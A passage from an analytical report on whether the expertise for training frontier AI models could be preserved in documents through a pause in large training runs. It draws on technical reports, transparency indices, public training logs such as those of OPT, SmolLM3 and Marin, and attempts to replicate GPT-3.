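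Much of the difficulty in the nuclear cases came from physical materials, which vary from batch to batch and depend on the skill of whoever casts or machines them. Code and data do not have this problem, so the laser and nuclear weapon cases probably understate the minimum AI training expertise that would survive in writing, except in chip manufacturing.

The coordination that Sims describes could be harder to preserve. A frontier run brings together specialists in data, hardware, training and evaluation, who have to divide up a limited supply of processors and agree when to stop. A run small enough to be legal might need only two or three people, who could maintain their individual skills without practising this coordination. The American weapons laboratories also had several billion dollars a year to keep thousands of specialists together. Companies that could no longer train better models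 would have little reason to pay to keep their teams together, and most of their experts would probably move to other work.

The length of the pause also matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a halt of two generations, and a halt of several decades under the MIRI draft would come close to that. A five-year pause, as in Plan A, is more like the halt of 1958. Most of the engineers would still be of working age, though some would have left, and the rest would have spent five years predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, without large training runs to check their predictions against.

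## What technical reports disclose and what they leave out

One of the scientists Collins interviewed about lasers thought nobody could build one from a published article. Journal articles are short, though, while AI developers' technical reports on their models can run to about fifty pages. After a long pause, newcomers would probably start with these reports, because each covers how a whole model was made, from data to testing.

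What a technical report discloses depends on who built the model. Long reports tend to accompany open-weight and fully open models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed and publish system cards, which mostly cover a model's capabilities, its risks and how the company tested it.

### What one detailed report contains

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) covers a model that reads both text and images and has 552 billion parameters in its main network. Like many recent models, it is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek gives the number of experts in a layer (384, plus one that every token uses), the number chosen for each token (six) and the size of each expert.

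The settings for the main run are just as exact. The batch size is 100.6 million tokens. The learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the parameters, rises for 2,000 steps and then stays at 2.6 × 10^-4 through the first 28 trillion tokens of training. It falls to a tenth of that by 40 trillion tokens and stays there until the run ends at 45 trillion.

A newcomer could copy these numbers but not tell how DeepSeek arrived at them. The company planned its large runs with a "scaling ladder", a series of experiments with increasingly large models and datasets, but it does not publish the results or how much computing power the experiments took. Hugging Face's rule of thumb puts the main run at about 4 × 10^24 operations, but there is no such rule for estimating the computing power used in the earlier experiments.

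Other developers have published some of what DeepSeek leaves out. The fullest release is *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. It includes every checkpoint, piece of training data and dependency that went into the models. The table compares DeepSeek's report with a fuller public example of each kind of detail.

| Detail | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | A fuller public example |
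|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Complete, down to the number of attention heads | *K2-Horizon* also names the models whose dimensions its team copied |
| Hyperparameters | Batch size, learning rate and optimiser settings | *K2-Horizon* adds the tests behind its batch size |
| Data sources and proportions | Broad kinds of source and one ratio | *Olmo 3* comes with the data itself |
| Filtering code | A description of the steps, without cut-offs | *Olmo 3* comes with every dependency |
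| Reinforcement learning tasks and rewards | How DeepSeek makes and checks tasks, and one reward formula | *Olmo 3* comes with the data for every stage |
| Computing power for experiments | Nothing | Hugging Face's figure of 161,280 processor-hours for SmolLM3, including debugging |
| Failed attempts | A handful of rejected options | *K2-Horizon* describes mathematics training that made its smallest model's output collapse |
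| Hardware faults | Nothing about the main run | The count of 419 failures in 54 days for Llama 3 |

DeepSeek's several paragraphs on data do not contain enough detail for anyone to reassemble the training set. For example, the company kept web images only if the accompanying text was relevant enough, but does not give the cut-off. It removed output from weaker models and poor machine translations, but does not explain how it recognised them. The only ratio it gives is seven text-only tokens for every token from data that includes images. It does not give the share of computer code, although Hugging Face's experience with SmolLM3 suggests that this share affects the result. A separate model card, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, lists the training text for an earlier DeepSeek model as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and the collection method as "undisclosed".

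The gap matters more in post-training. DeepSeek used standard algorithms there, and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better training data and tasks. It explains how AI agents turn software projects into coding tasks:

1. One agent checks that a project can run and that a program can test it automatically. It then chooses a starting point and designs the task and its tests.
2. Another agent sets up the task in an isolated container and removes anything that would give away the solution.
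3. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and for ways to cheat.
4. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes back for checking.

Competent newcomers could build something similar from this description, but they would have to find their own raw material. Much of DeepSeek's came from its employees and outside partners, who used its latest model in their daily work and sent back records of their sessions. The rest came from public software projects above a popularity threshold that the report does not specify. In the last stage, the model also learned from more than 40 teacher models. DeepSeek offers the finished model for download, but the report does not mention plans to release the teachers.

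Some of the other gaps would be cheap to fill. To discourage needlessly long reasoning, DeepSeek subtracts a penalty from the model's reward:

penalty = min(*C*, *k*(*b*) × *ℓ* / *L*), where *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × e^(−(*b* − *b*_min)/*τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the length of the reasoning, *L* is a reference length and *C* is the largest penalty allowed. The user's requested level of effort is *b*, and *b*_min is the lowest level used in training. The penalty for each extra token shrinks as the user requests more effort, and *τ* sets how quickly. DeepSeek publishes the formula but not the values of its constants. Newcomers could probably find workable values by trying a few on a small model, but collecting thousands of good tasks would take them much longer.

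The report also describes a few failures. Its few sentences on scheduling in reinforcement learning, for example, could save a newcomer from repeating two mistakes. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at once, and some take much longer than others. DeepSeek first handed out new problems in whole batches, which made the training measurements swing wildly. It then replaced each problem as soon as the model had finished a whole group of attempts at it, but one slow attempt could hold up the group. DeepSeek kept its third method, which counts finished attempts regardless of which problem they belong to.

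DeepSeek does not give the number of processors it used or how often they failed. Its only comment on the main run is that training went ahead "with no instability".

### Reports from other developers

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (July 2026) covers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company says the model's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, and credits both its new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". Moonshot AI's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives details of the architecture, including its 93 layers and 896 experts, 16 of which are selected for each token. Six software repositories accompany the report, according to independent research notes that are also titled *Kimi K3*. One contains the isolated environments Moonshot used to train agents with reinforcement learning, though anyone who reused it would still need tasks to run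 in them.

Moonshot disclosed much less about its next model, which it announced in October 2026 with a launch post rather than a technical report (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company said it had reworked its training software so that extra computing power for reinforcement learning gives stable returns. Newcomers would want to know how, but Maier describes most of the post as a list of benchmark gains. The exception is a frank account of how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write programs that exploit security flaws.

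Following a report can also require things that are not on paper. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters. Its developers narrowed a pool of 20 trillion tokens to a mixture of 10 trillion, and copied about 2.3% of the model's starting parameters from its predecessor. They call the recipe "a reusable path" for building models in other underserved languages, but following all of it would require an earlier model to copy from.

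Closed laboratories disclose far less about training. According to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a web summary of a yearly survey of the field, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI increasingly withhold their dataset sizes, parameter counts and computing costs. Without parameter and token counts, a newcomer cannot even apply the rule of thumb for estimating how large a run was. System cards describe tests and results, so they may still help with evaluation, but they would not help anyone set up a training run.

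### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford project has measured disclosure across the industry since 2023. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives developers an average of 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the average at 41, still four points above the first edition's. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including new ones on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use.

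Companies were most secretive about training data and the computing power used in training. Disclosure in these areas was also weak in 2024, when developers averaged 46% on the indicators for the resources that go into a model, compared with 61% for the model itself and 65% for its release and use.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and that of Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. However, part of the fall in the average has causes other than growing secrecy. The researchers revised the original indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. They also added companies they had never scored.

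The index is also a poor measure of how much a newcomer could learn about training. Companies score points for disclosing many things that matter to customers and regulators but would not help anyone build a model. The blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index* reports scores of 95 for IBM, 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, yet rivals have borrowed designs from both DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index is more useful for comparing kinds of information. Like DeepSeek's report, it indicates that data is much harder to find out about than architecture.

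### Why details are missing

A detail may be missing because the company withheld it, the writers dropped it, or nobody realised it mattered, and each reason affects the floor differently.

Companies withhold details when publishing them would help competitors, invite lawsuits over the training data or make the model easier to misuse. Engineers use these details every day, so companies' files usually contain them. For the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers gave Stanford researchers new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. On 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer earned a point, so companies can write down and publish nearly all of this information. Stanford HAI likewise concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

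When a lab leaves details out of its technical reports, it mainly reduces what outsiders could learn from them after a pause. DeepSeek, for example, must have a list of its data sources and the cut-offs in its filters. Its successors could read these if the company kept them through a pause, but the written record would be lost if the company closed and deleted its files.

Writers drop other details because the report is already long or because an experiment failed. Hugging Face complains that reports show only what worked. Failed experiments usually leave traces inside the company, such as settings files, results and messages between colleagues. Somebody searching these traces decades later would need to work out which results were trustworthy and which came from a bug.

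Records of failure save time because they narrow the search. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to do something and only one works. A newcomer who tries them in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average. If a record lists 15 of the 19 failures, five options remain and the average falls to three.

The record has to include the reason for each rejection, though. DeepSeek left a component called a short convolution out of its model's memory module because the performance gain was too small to justify complicating the software that runs the finished model. Listing the component only as "rejected" would mislead a team with different software, which might do better to keep it.

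Reporting only successes also makes training look easier than it is. DeepSeek reports no instability in its main run, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. But the largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks. Newcomers who had read only the first two reports might budget for one clean run, then mistake ordinary problems for a sign that their whole approach was wrong.

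People can't write down details they haven't noticed, such as the height of the capacitor in the laser laboratories. In a minor example from AI, DeepSeek began collecting images and discovered that its web crawler, the program that gathers pages, strongly favoured pages made up mostly of text. The company had little reason to notice this bias while it was training text models, so an account of the crawler from that time would probably have left it out.

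Engineers can also know that something works without knowing why. An online guide to *DeepSeek-V4* describes the report as most candid about training stability, which depends on techniques that DeepSeek does not fully understand. Newcomers could copy these techniques, but they could not learn from the report or any internal file when to expect them to fail.

An exact copy of the training framework would preserve some unnoticed details, such as a default setting that turns out to be essential, but the copy would help less once newcomers had to change the run. DeepSeek could also adjust the data mixture and choice of teachers during the last stage of post-training, and a log of those changes might not include the reasons.

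Outsiders often cannot tell why a report leaves something out. DeepSeek might have omitted hardware faults because they would reveal something about its processors, because it thought readers would find them dull, or because there were few of them. If the company has detailed records of the faults, whoever resumes its work after a pause would start with an advantage over the public. If it does not, they would have to relearn how to handle the faults.

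### What rivals have built from reports

Despite these gaps, competitors have been able to build on published methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, have borrowed from each other. The optimiser Muon first appeared in 2024, and in February 2025 Moonshot explained how to use it in large runs. According to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*, Moonshot's changes included adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and controlling the size of the update to each parameter. Later that year, Moonshot combined an improved version of Muon with a design from DeepSeek-V3 to make Kimi K2.

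DeepSeek then adopted Muon for its own models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the company scales the optimiser's updates by 0.18 and notes that Moonshot had used 0.2. DeepSeek also applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units a model uses to relate tokens to each other, and cites Kimi K3 as further evidence that this works. Each company learned something useful from the other's papers, apparently without exchanging staff or making visits like those the laser builders needed.

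Chinese developers have largely settled on the same basic design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, reports that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 share a basic architecture but differ in details such as how they balance work between experts. The K2-Horizon team took the expert design of its two largest models from an earlier DeepSeek paper and added three components of its own to improve capability and stability. Newcomers would therefore not have to invent an architecture, and losing any single report would do little harm.

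Architecture is well documented partly because a developer that releases a model's weights has to release its design as well. Nobody can run the model without knowing how its layers fit together. But developers can withhold the training data and reinforcement learning tasks without making the model less useful.

DeepSeek's results suggest that a team with good data can train a strong model using published algorithms. With standard post-training methods, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on the coding test DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, though it scored well below Opus 5 on some harder tests. The results also show how much unpublished training data matters. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched a DeepSeek model with three times as many parameters, and the company attributes this partly to better training data.

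The teams that borrowed these methods were also experienced. DeepSeek could test Moonshot's optimiser on its own data, with working software and engineers who knew what a normal run looked like. Newcomers would find it harder even to choose between two published numbers. DeepSeek's batch, for example, is about three times the size that the K2-Horizon team chose. The difference might come from the optimiser, the model, the data or the number of processors. An experienced team could guess which and run a few tests to check, but a team training its first large model might have to run many more.

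## Public training logs and fully open releases

A few teams have published the failures that technical reports tend to omit, most directly in the logbooks that engineers keep during a training run. For people restarting frontier training after a pause, reading these logbooks would be the closest substitute for watching an earlier team work.

### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

Meta built OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to match OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2022 it published the 114-page logbook its on-call engineers kept. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main events. Training took about two months on 992 processors. Engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. The team estimates that software restarted the run at least 70 more times.

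The manual restarts followed a routine that a newcomer could copy. Engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

They had more trouble when the loss diverged, meaning it rose and did not come back down. Their main remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. They also published a rule for choosing the checkpoint, which most advice of this kind lacks. OPT's 16-bit number format could not represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during training. Engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to drop suddenly to zero, while the values passing through the model's last layer rose sharply. They therefore picked checkpoints at which the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which those values fell.

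The team also recorded fixes that failed or only partly worked. Training soon stalled with a simpler optimiser, so the engineers switched back. Resetting the scaling factor resolved some divergences but not others.

Some of this advice is out of date because many later runs use bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values and usually needs no scaling factor. Newcomers could not apply the rule as written to those runs, but they could still look for another measurement that changes before the loss does. They would not learn which one from the logbook, because Meta's engineers had found a correlation without establishing its cause.

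BigScience, a research workshop launched by Hugging Face, published similar chronicles for BLOOM, a model of almost the same size. According to Foreman, that training run used 384 processors for three and a half months. Hugging Face says it started the project because it worried that only a few companies would have the knowledge.

### Why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3

Hugging Face's playbook was written after the training run, so it explains the engineers' reasoning more fully than notes typed at night during a run. The team had to deal with four problems before SmolLM3 could train for nearly a month on 384 processors.

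The training run slowed sharply within hours of its first launch. The slowdowns coincided with slow disk reads, which occurred because the shared storage was almost full and kept evicting parts of the 24-terabyte dataset. The engineers copied the data onto each machine's own disks. They also kept a spare machine with the data already loaded, because copying it to a replacement took an hour and a half.

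Sharp drops in training speed continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops were worse when the planned run was longer, which led the team to the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the processors. It was building an index that grew with every step, so the team replaced it with the dataloader from its previous model, SmolLM2.

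The loss then looked noisier. The replacement read each document in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The engineers reshuffled the data and launched again.

The fourth problem, the bug in the random starting values, was the one that cost them a restart. For two days nothing in the logs looked wrong, until SmolLM3's test scores at about 1 trillion tokens fell short of SmolLM2's at the same point. The team found the cause by elimination:

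1. It had already tested every change to the architecture and data, so it suspected the training framework.
2. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across processors. SmolLM2 had fitted on one processor, but SmolLM3 needed two.
3. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's settings twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss and did worse on tests.
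4. They compared the weights from the two versions and found that both processors had used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. The two halves of each layer therefore began with correlated weights.
5. They added each processor's number to its seed and repeated the comparison, and the gap disappeared. Two further checks on models with 3 billion parameters also came out as expected.

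All this took one day after the team noticed the gap. The team then restarted the run from the beginning because it expected the flawed model to be about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

The team had not suspected tensor parallelism earlier because its ablations had also used it and had produced sensible results. If every experiment contains the same fault, comparing them will not expose it. A newcomer could learn that from the playbook and apply it to an unrelated bug.

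The playbook also contains a mistake in its account of the dataloader, where the settings for the short and long test runs appear under each other's headings. A careful reader can correct this from the step counts, but other mistakes might be harder to spot, especially once nobody is left to ask.

### Learning by doing with two or three people

Hugging Face argues that people learn training by doing it. If so, a team that stops for five years will lose much of its skill, and documents will not fully replace it. But the company also says that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. If that is true, most of the necessary skill must already be in published designs, datasets and software, which would outlast the people.

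The claims are compatible if the two or three people are veterans. Hugging Face's team had already trained StarCoder, StarCoder2 and two earlier SmolLM models, and it drew on that experience for three of its four fixes. It had a working dataloader to fall back on and SmolLM2's checkpoints for comparison, and the noisy loss reminded the team of a shuffling bug from a few years before.

Newcomers can now read about all three, so each successive account lets them start with a little more knowledge. They will still meet problems that no one has written about. Hugging Face warns that even for a team that has trained a dozen models, "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you".

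If the claim about team size is right, a government planning to cheat on a pause could keep a handful of experienced people employed and give them the records, without preserving a whole research community. Hugging Face says, though, that a team needs a few more people for post-training.

### What one person could do at Marin

Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024, provides evidence on how small a training team can be. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and on most days one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one full-time employee "is actually not enough to babysit a large training run", at least on borrowed processors that the owner could take back at any time.

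According to Marin's retrospective, the problem was that the loss spiked far more often than it had on the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Because the run was public, outsiders could look at the loss curve and offer advice. Some told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Even with a complete record of the loss, people experienced in reading such curves disagreed about how serious the spikes were.

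The team first put a tighter cap on the size of each update, then filtered out unusually large updates, and then skipped them altogether. It also accidentally switched the filter off for several thousand steps. None of these measures stopped the spikes, which became unmanageable at step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimiser's saved state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimiser did not work.

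Finally, the team added QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities a model compares when it relates one token to another. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

Other developers had already reported that QK-Norm helped large models, and Marin's team had considered it before the run. The retrospective attributes the decision to leave it out partly to "some hubris" after the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had both been stable without it. The team was harsher in its working log, describing Marin as "too proud, too foolish to try" what everyone else had learned. But there was a reasonable case for leaving it out, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. Marin's engineers had the right answer in writing, but they also had some evidence that they didn't need it, and newcomers working from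 an archive would face many choices like this.

Logs seldom cover the options a team passed over. Even Marin's candid retrospective does not list lowering the learning rate, which had worked for Meta, among the remedies attempted, or explain why it is missing.

The retrospective describes misleading symptoms very well. Late in training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a standard mathematics test. The cause was that questions from the test had leaked into the training data. Such leaks normally raise a score, but the leaked copies used a different format, so the model assigned the original format a low probability and did worse on it. Newcomers who saw such a low score would probably look for missing mathematics data rather than leaked test questions.

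### Recording the reasons for a design

Marin has since moved to Open Athena, a nonprofit, and grown from one full-time employee to ten. In 2026 it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and anyone could follow the training live. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) explains that the team published a prediction of the model's final score in advance, based on runs 300 times smaller.

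Hall calls the run boring. Machines failed, but software recovered each time, and the team never needed a pager system for on-call engineers. Hall missed the preparations, first because he was on holiday and then because he had a tropical fever, and he reports that his absence barely disrupted the project. The project no longer depended on the knowledge of one of its founders, although his colleagues were still there and had more than documents to rely on.

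A smooth run leaves few incidents to study, so this record is most useful for what it shows about preparation. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes how he looked for problems nobody had thought of. The team used the new processors as heavily as it could for a month before launch, and he read through large numbers of plots by hand. One calculation turned out to fail about once in 10,000 steps, and only in about one run out of ten. Another test tried a new way of adjusting the part of the model that reads in tokens. It looked fine at the normal learning rate, where the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. When the rate was raised by 20%, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, so the team dropped the new method for that part.

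Dial also gives the reasons for the design. The team had 768 processors from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December, so it cared most about how fast each design would actually run on that hardware. It first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, because that was the largest that would fit on a single rack of processors. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) explains how dividing the work differently, so that each expert stays on its assigned processors, made room for 535 billion. In exchange, the team accepted dropping 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. A reader with different hardware and no deadline could see which of these reasons still applied.

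Marin's data work is equally open. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin ran just over 1,000 small experiments on text from 152 public datasets to choose its data mixture. Unlike DeepSeek, Marin published the results.

Post-training produces a much messier record. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the record Marin's team kept while post-training Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters. It covers more than 100 post-trained versions, each with its data, code and design decisions. Only 14 of them led to the released model, so most of the record covers attempts the team did not take further. Newcomers could use it to avoid repeating those attempts. According to Feuer, however, there is little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning, and the open software for it is immature. He puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind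 the best open-weight models of similar size.

Outsiders have already used these records to improve Snowball. Researchers at Berkeley and at Jülich in Germany, for example, trained it to work better as a coding agent and to correct its own mistakes. But they could also talk to Marin's team on the chat service Discord, so their success does not show what they could have done by reading alone. Part of the record is also on Discord, and somebody would have to copy it before a long pause, because a company that runs a chat service has no particular reason to keep conversations for decades.

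### Releases that let readers resume a run

Researchers can use fully open releases to answer some questions that the developers never wrote about. The *Olmo 3* release includes its training logs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a smaller model trained on AMD processors, released with checkpoints from every major stage of training, including reinforcement learning. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, may be the most thorough recent example. Its developers released 386 full training states, the exact order of the data and the settings for every run in the paper.

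A full training state contains everything the software needs to resume the run from that point. If a log doesn't explain why the engineers left the learning rate unchanged at some step, a reader can load the nearest state, change the learning rate and see what happens. Newcomers could practise by resuming a run shortly before a known spike and trying to prevent it.

Each trial of the method uses computing power, and resuming a large model takes a large cluster. The SwaFlow team saved a state every 20 billion tokens but did not release them all, so a reader may have to resume training from earlier than the point they want to study. Still, the team trained on a public dataset that the Olmo developers had assembled and built its training code on a public framework, without needing the people behind either to hand over their work in person.

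### Teaching newcomers from real runs

Argonne's August 2026 course is for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models. They resemble the competent newcomers who would matter after a pause. Foreman teaches from Argonne's own runs, including the failures.

One incident shows how a team can turn a skill into software. On a Friday evening in May, a run on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer stopped producing output after step 37. There was no error message, and a simple check would have found the program still running. After 30 minutes without output, a monitoring program stopped the job. It could not identify the faulty machine, so it replaced one as a guess and restarted the job. Without anyone intervening, the job reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out. Students on the course can get the same protection by adding a few options to the command that launches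 a run.

Foreman also separates lessons that transfer to other machines from those that do not. On any machine, it is worth repeating a short run after a software update to check that the results match exactly. But the optimiser and the settings for communication between processors have to be tuned again for each system. In short trials for Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model, an optimiser called mano appeared to have the safest range of learning rates, but in the real run it failed first, at step 5. A standard rule for raising the learning rate along with the batch size made the model fail at step 7 instead of step 29.

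The course can only cover what Argonne has learned, and by August the laboratory had finished only two models, each with 2 billion parameters. Its two runs at 20 billion were 13% and 3% complete. Foreman's slides cite the OPT logbook and the papers on BLOOM and Llama 3, so the staff knew the public record, and they also had Aurora, one of the world's largest computers. Their limited progress is a reason not to expect too much from documents, but other difficulties may also explain it. Aurora uses Intel processors, for which the staff must maintain their own version of the training software, and Argonne shares the machine among many projects.

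### How logged runs compare with the frontier

Hugging Face's rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how large these runs were.

| Run | Approximate operations | Public record of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne's longest 2-billion-parameter run | 9 × 10^22 | Course slides and linked write-ups |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10^23 | Playbook |
| OPT-175B | 3 × 10^23 | Logbook |
| Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | Working log and retrospective |
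| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10^24 | Live log, design discussions and forecasts |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | Nearly 10^25 | Technical report only |

Marin's latest run was therefore about eight times the size of OPT-175B, but only about a quarter the size of DeepSeek-V4. The gap to the leading closed models is probably wider, though their developers no longer publish enough to calculate it.

Larger clusters fail more often. The 419 failures in Meta's Llama 3 run amount to roughly one per 2,100 processor-days. At the same rate, a cluster the size of Marin's would stop about 30 times in an 80-day run, while one with 100,000 processors would stop every half hour. Engineers who had worked only on the smaller cluster could have handled each stoppage by hand, but they could not keep up that way on the larger one.

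Meta's totals are useful for some decisions. Suppose each checkpoint halts training for *s* seconds, failures come every *M* seconds on average, and the team saves every *T* seconds. Saving then takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. Each failure destroys *T*/2 seconds of work on average, which costs a further fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when

*T* = √(2*sM*).

If a run fails every three hours and each save halts training for 24 seconds (about what Foreman measured for Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model), *T* is 720 seconds, so the team should save about every 12 minutes. A newcomer can work that out without talking to anyone from Meta.

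Software could not handle about four of the 419 interruptions. In those cases, somebody at Meta had to work out what had happened and decide whether to repair the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or carry on. The totals don't show how they made those decisions.

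## Teams that rebuilt models from published descriptions

When a laboratory publishes a paper but doesn't release its code and data, other teams often try to build the same model. These attempts are natural experiments in how well the paper describes the model, because the copy's scores can be compared with the original's. The best evidence comes from attempts to copy OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

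### How long it took to copy GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, gave the architecture and hyperparameters of a model with 175 billion parameters, but the company did not release the weights or training code. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier, a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced what other developers did next. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture, started from random weights and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

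By that standard, 23 months passed before a team succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3. Meta's team did so with OPT-175B, the model with the 114-page logbook. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals for the costs.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
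| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's project took about 11 weeks, so most of the 23-month delay after the paper came before the project started. Cottier thinks the cost of computing power held developers back most, followed by a shortage of people who could train models of this size. Access to data and published methods was not a serious obstacle. Much of the fall in cost came from better hardware, since Meta's processors could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier calculated the second row of the table by multiplying the cost of the final run by an assumed factor, so it is not evidence that Meta wasted less on failed attempts.

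DeepMind moved much faster and had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months, though it was not trying to make a copy. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and processors, and had lacked only the insight that scaling up a language model would improve it so predictably. People who resumed training after a pause would start with that insight, just as anyone rebuilding a nuclear weapon would know that one can work, but they would not have DeepMind's engineers.

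### What the copies took from the paper

Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by EleutherAI, a largely volunteer collective. EleutherAI had not succeeded, but it had produced a smaller model, which *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. The model has 20 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 96 processors that a cloud company provided.

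EleutherAI could not afford to search for good hyperparameters for its 20-billion-parameter model, so it borrowed OpenAI's from GPT-3. No version of GPT-3 was that size, so the team chose a learning rate between those of the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Black and colleagues print the result as 0.97 × 10^-5, but OpenAI's published rates for those two versions were 1.0 × 10^-4 and 0.6 × 10^-4, so the exponent should almost certainly be -4. A newcomer who copied the printed rate would train at a tenth of the intended one, and might not notice, because the loss would still fall.

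EleutherAI had also changed the architecture, the data and the way it split text into tokens. Black and colleagues think the borrowed settings were almost certainly no longer the best, and may never have been. They call the training data the biggest known unknown in comparing their model with GPT-3. The code also mistakenly gave two parts of each layer separate components for rescaling their inputs, when they were supposed to share one. By the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. Later experiments on small models found that the mistake made no difference, unlike Hugging Face's mistake with SmolLM3.

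Cottier estimates that borrowing the hyperparameters shortened EleutherAI's project by about a month, though it might have saved no time. He also estimates that published hyperparameters save 8% of the computing power needed for a replication, with a range of 1% to 20%. He reasoned that finding good settings from scratch takes about 16% of the total, then halved this because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. For a project the size of Meta's, the 8% saving is worth about $440,000. If a pause left newcomers with no published settings, the loss would be closer to the full 16%, and probably more for people who had never tuned a large model.

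Meta also followed GPT-3's design, with some changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it used a batch of 2 million tokens, against GPT-3's 3.2 million, and a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4, double OpenAI's. The engineers later had to lower the rate several times when the loss diverged. The higher starting rate may have contributed to the divergence, although Zhang and colleagues do not make that connection. If it did, the GPT-3 paper contained a safer rate and Meta departed from it, much as Marin did with QK-Norm.

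Meta then had trouble establishing whether it had succeeded. On 16 standard tasks without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both model families' scores were erratic as model size increased. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test even when they ran OpenAI's own model through its public interface, so their testing method presumably differed from OpenAI's. Newcomers could easily have the same problem. If their model scored lower than an old paper reported, they would not know whether the model was worse or the test was different, unless they could still run the old model.

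Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, which only just met his threshold for a successful copy. After a reader questioned whether it should count, Cottier acknowledged that he had missed some important evidence and said he should probably flag the issue. If OPT-175B does not count, the first successful copy took longer than 23 months to appear.

The two teams also relied on public material from outside OpenAI. Both used NVIDIA's Megatron software to split the model across processors. Meta trained partly on the Pile, a dataset assembled by EleutherAI, but left out some portions because they made a 1.3-billion-parameter test model unstable. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which tools and datasets spread first and make it easier to build the model. Those tools and datasets are records too, and newcomers could use them after a pause if the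 software still ran.

### Why experienced teams need documents less

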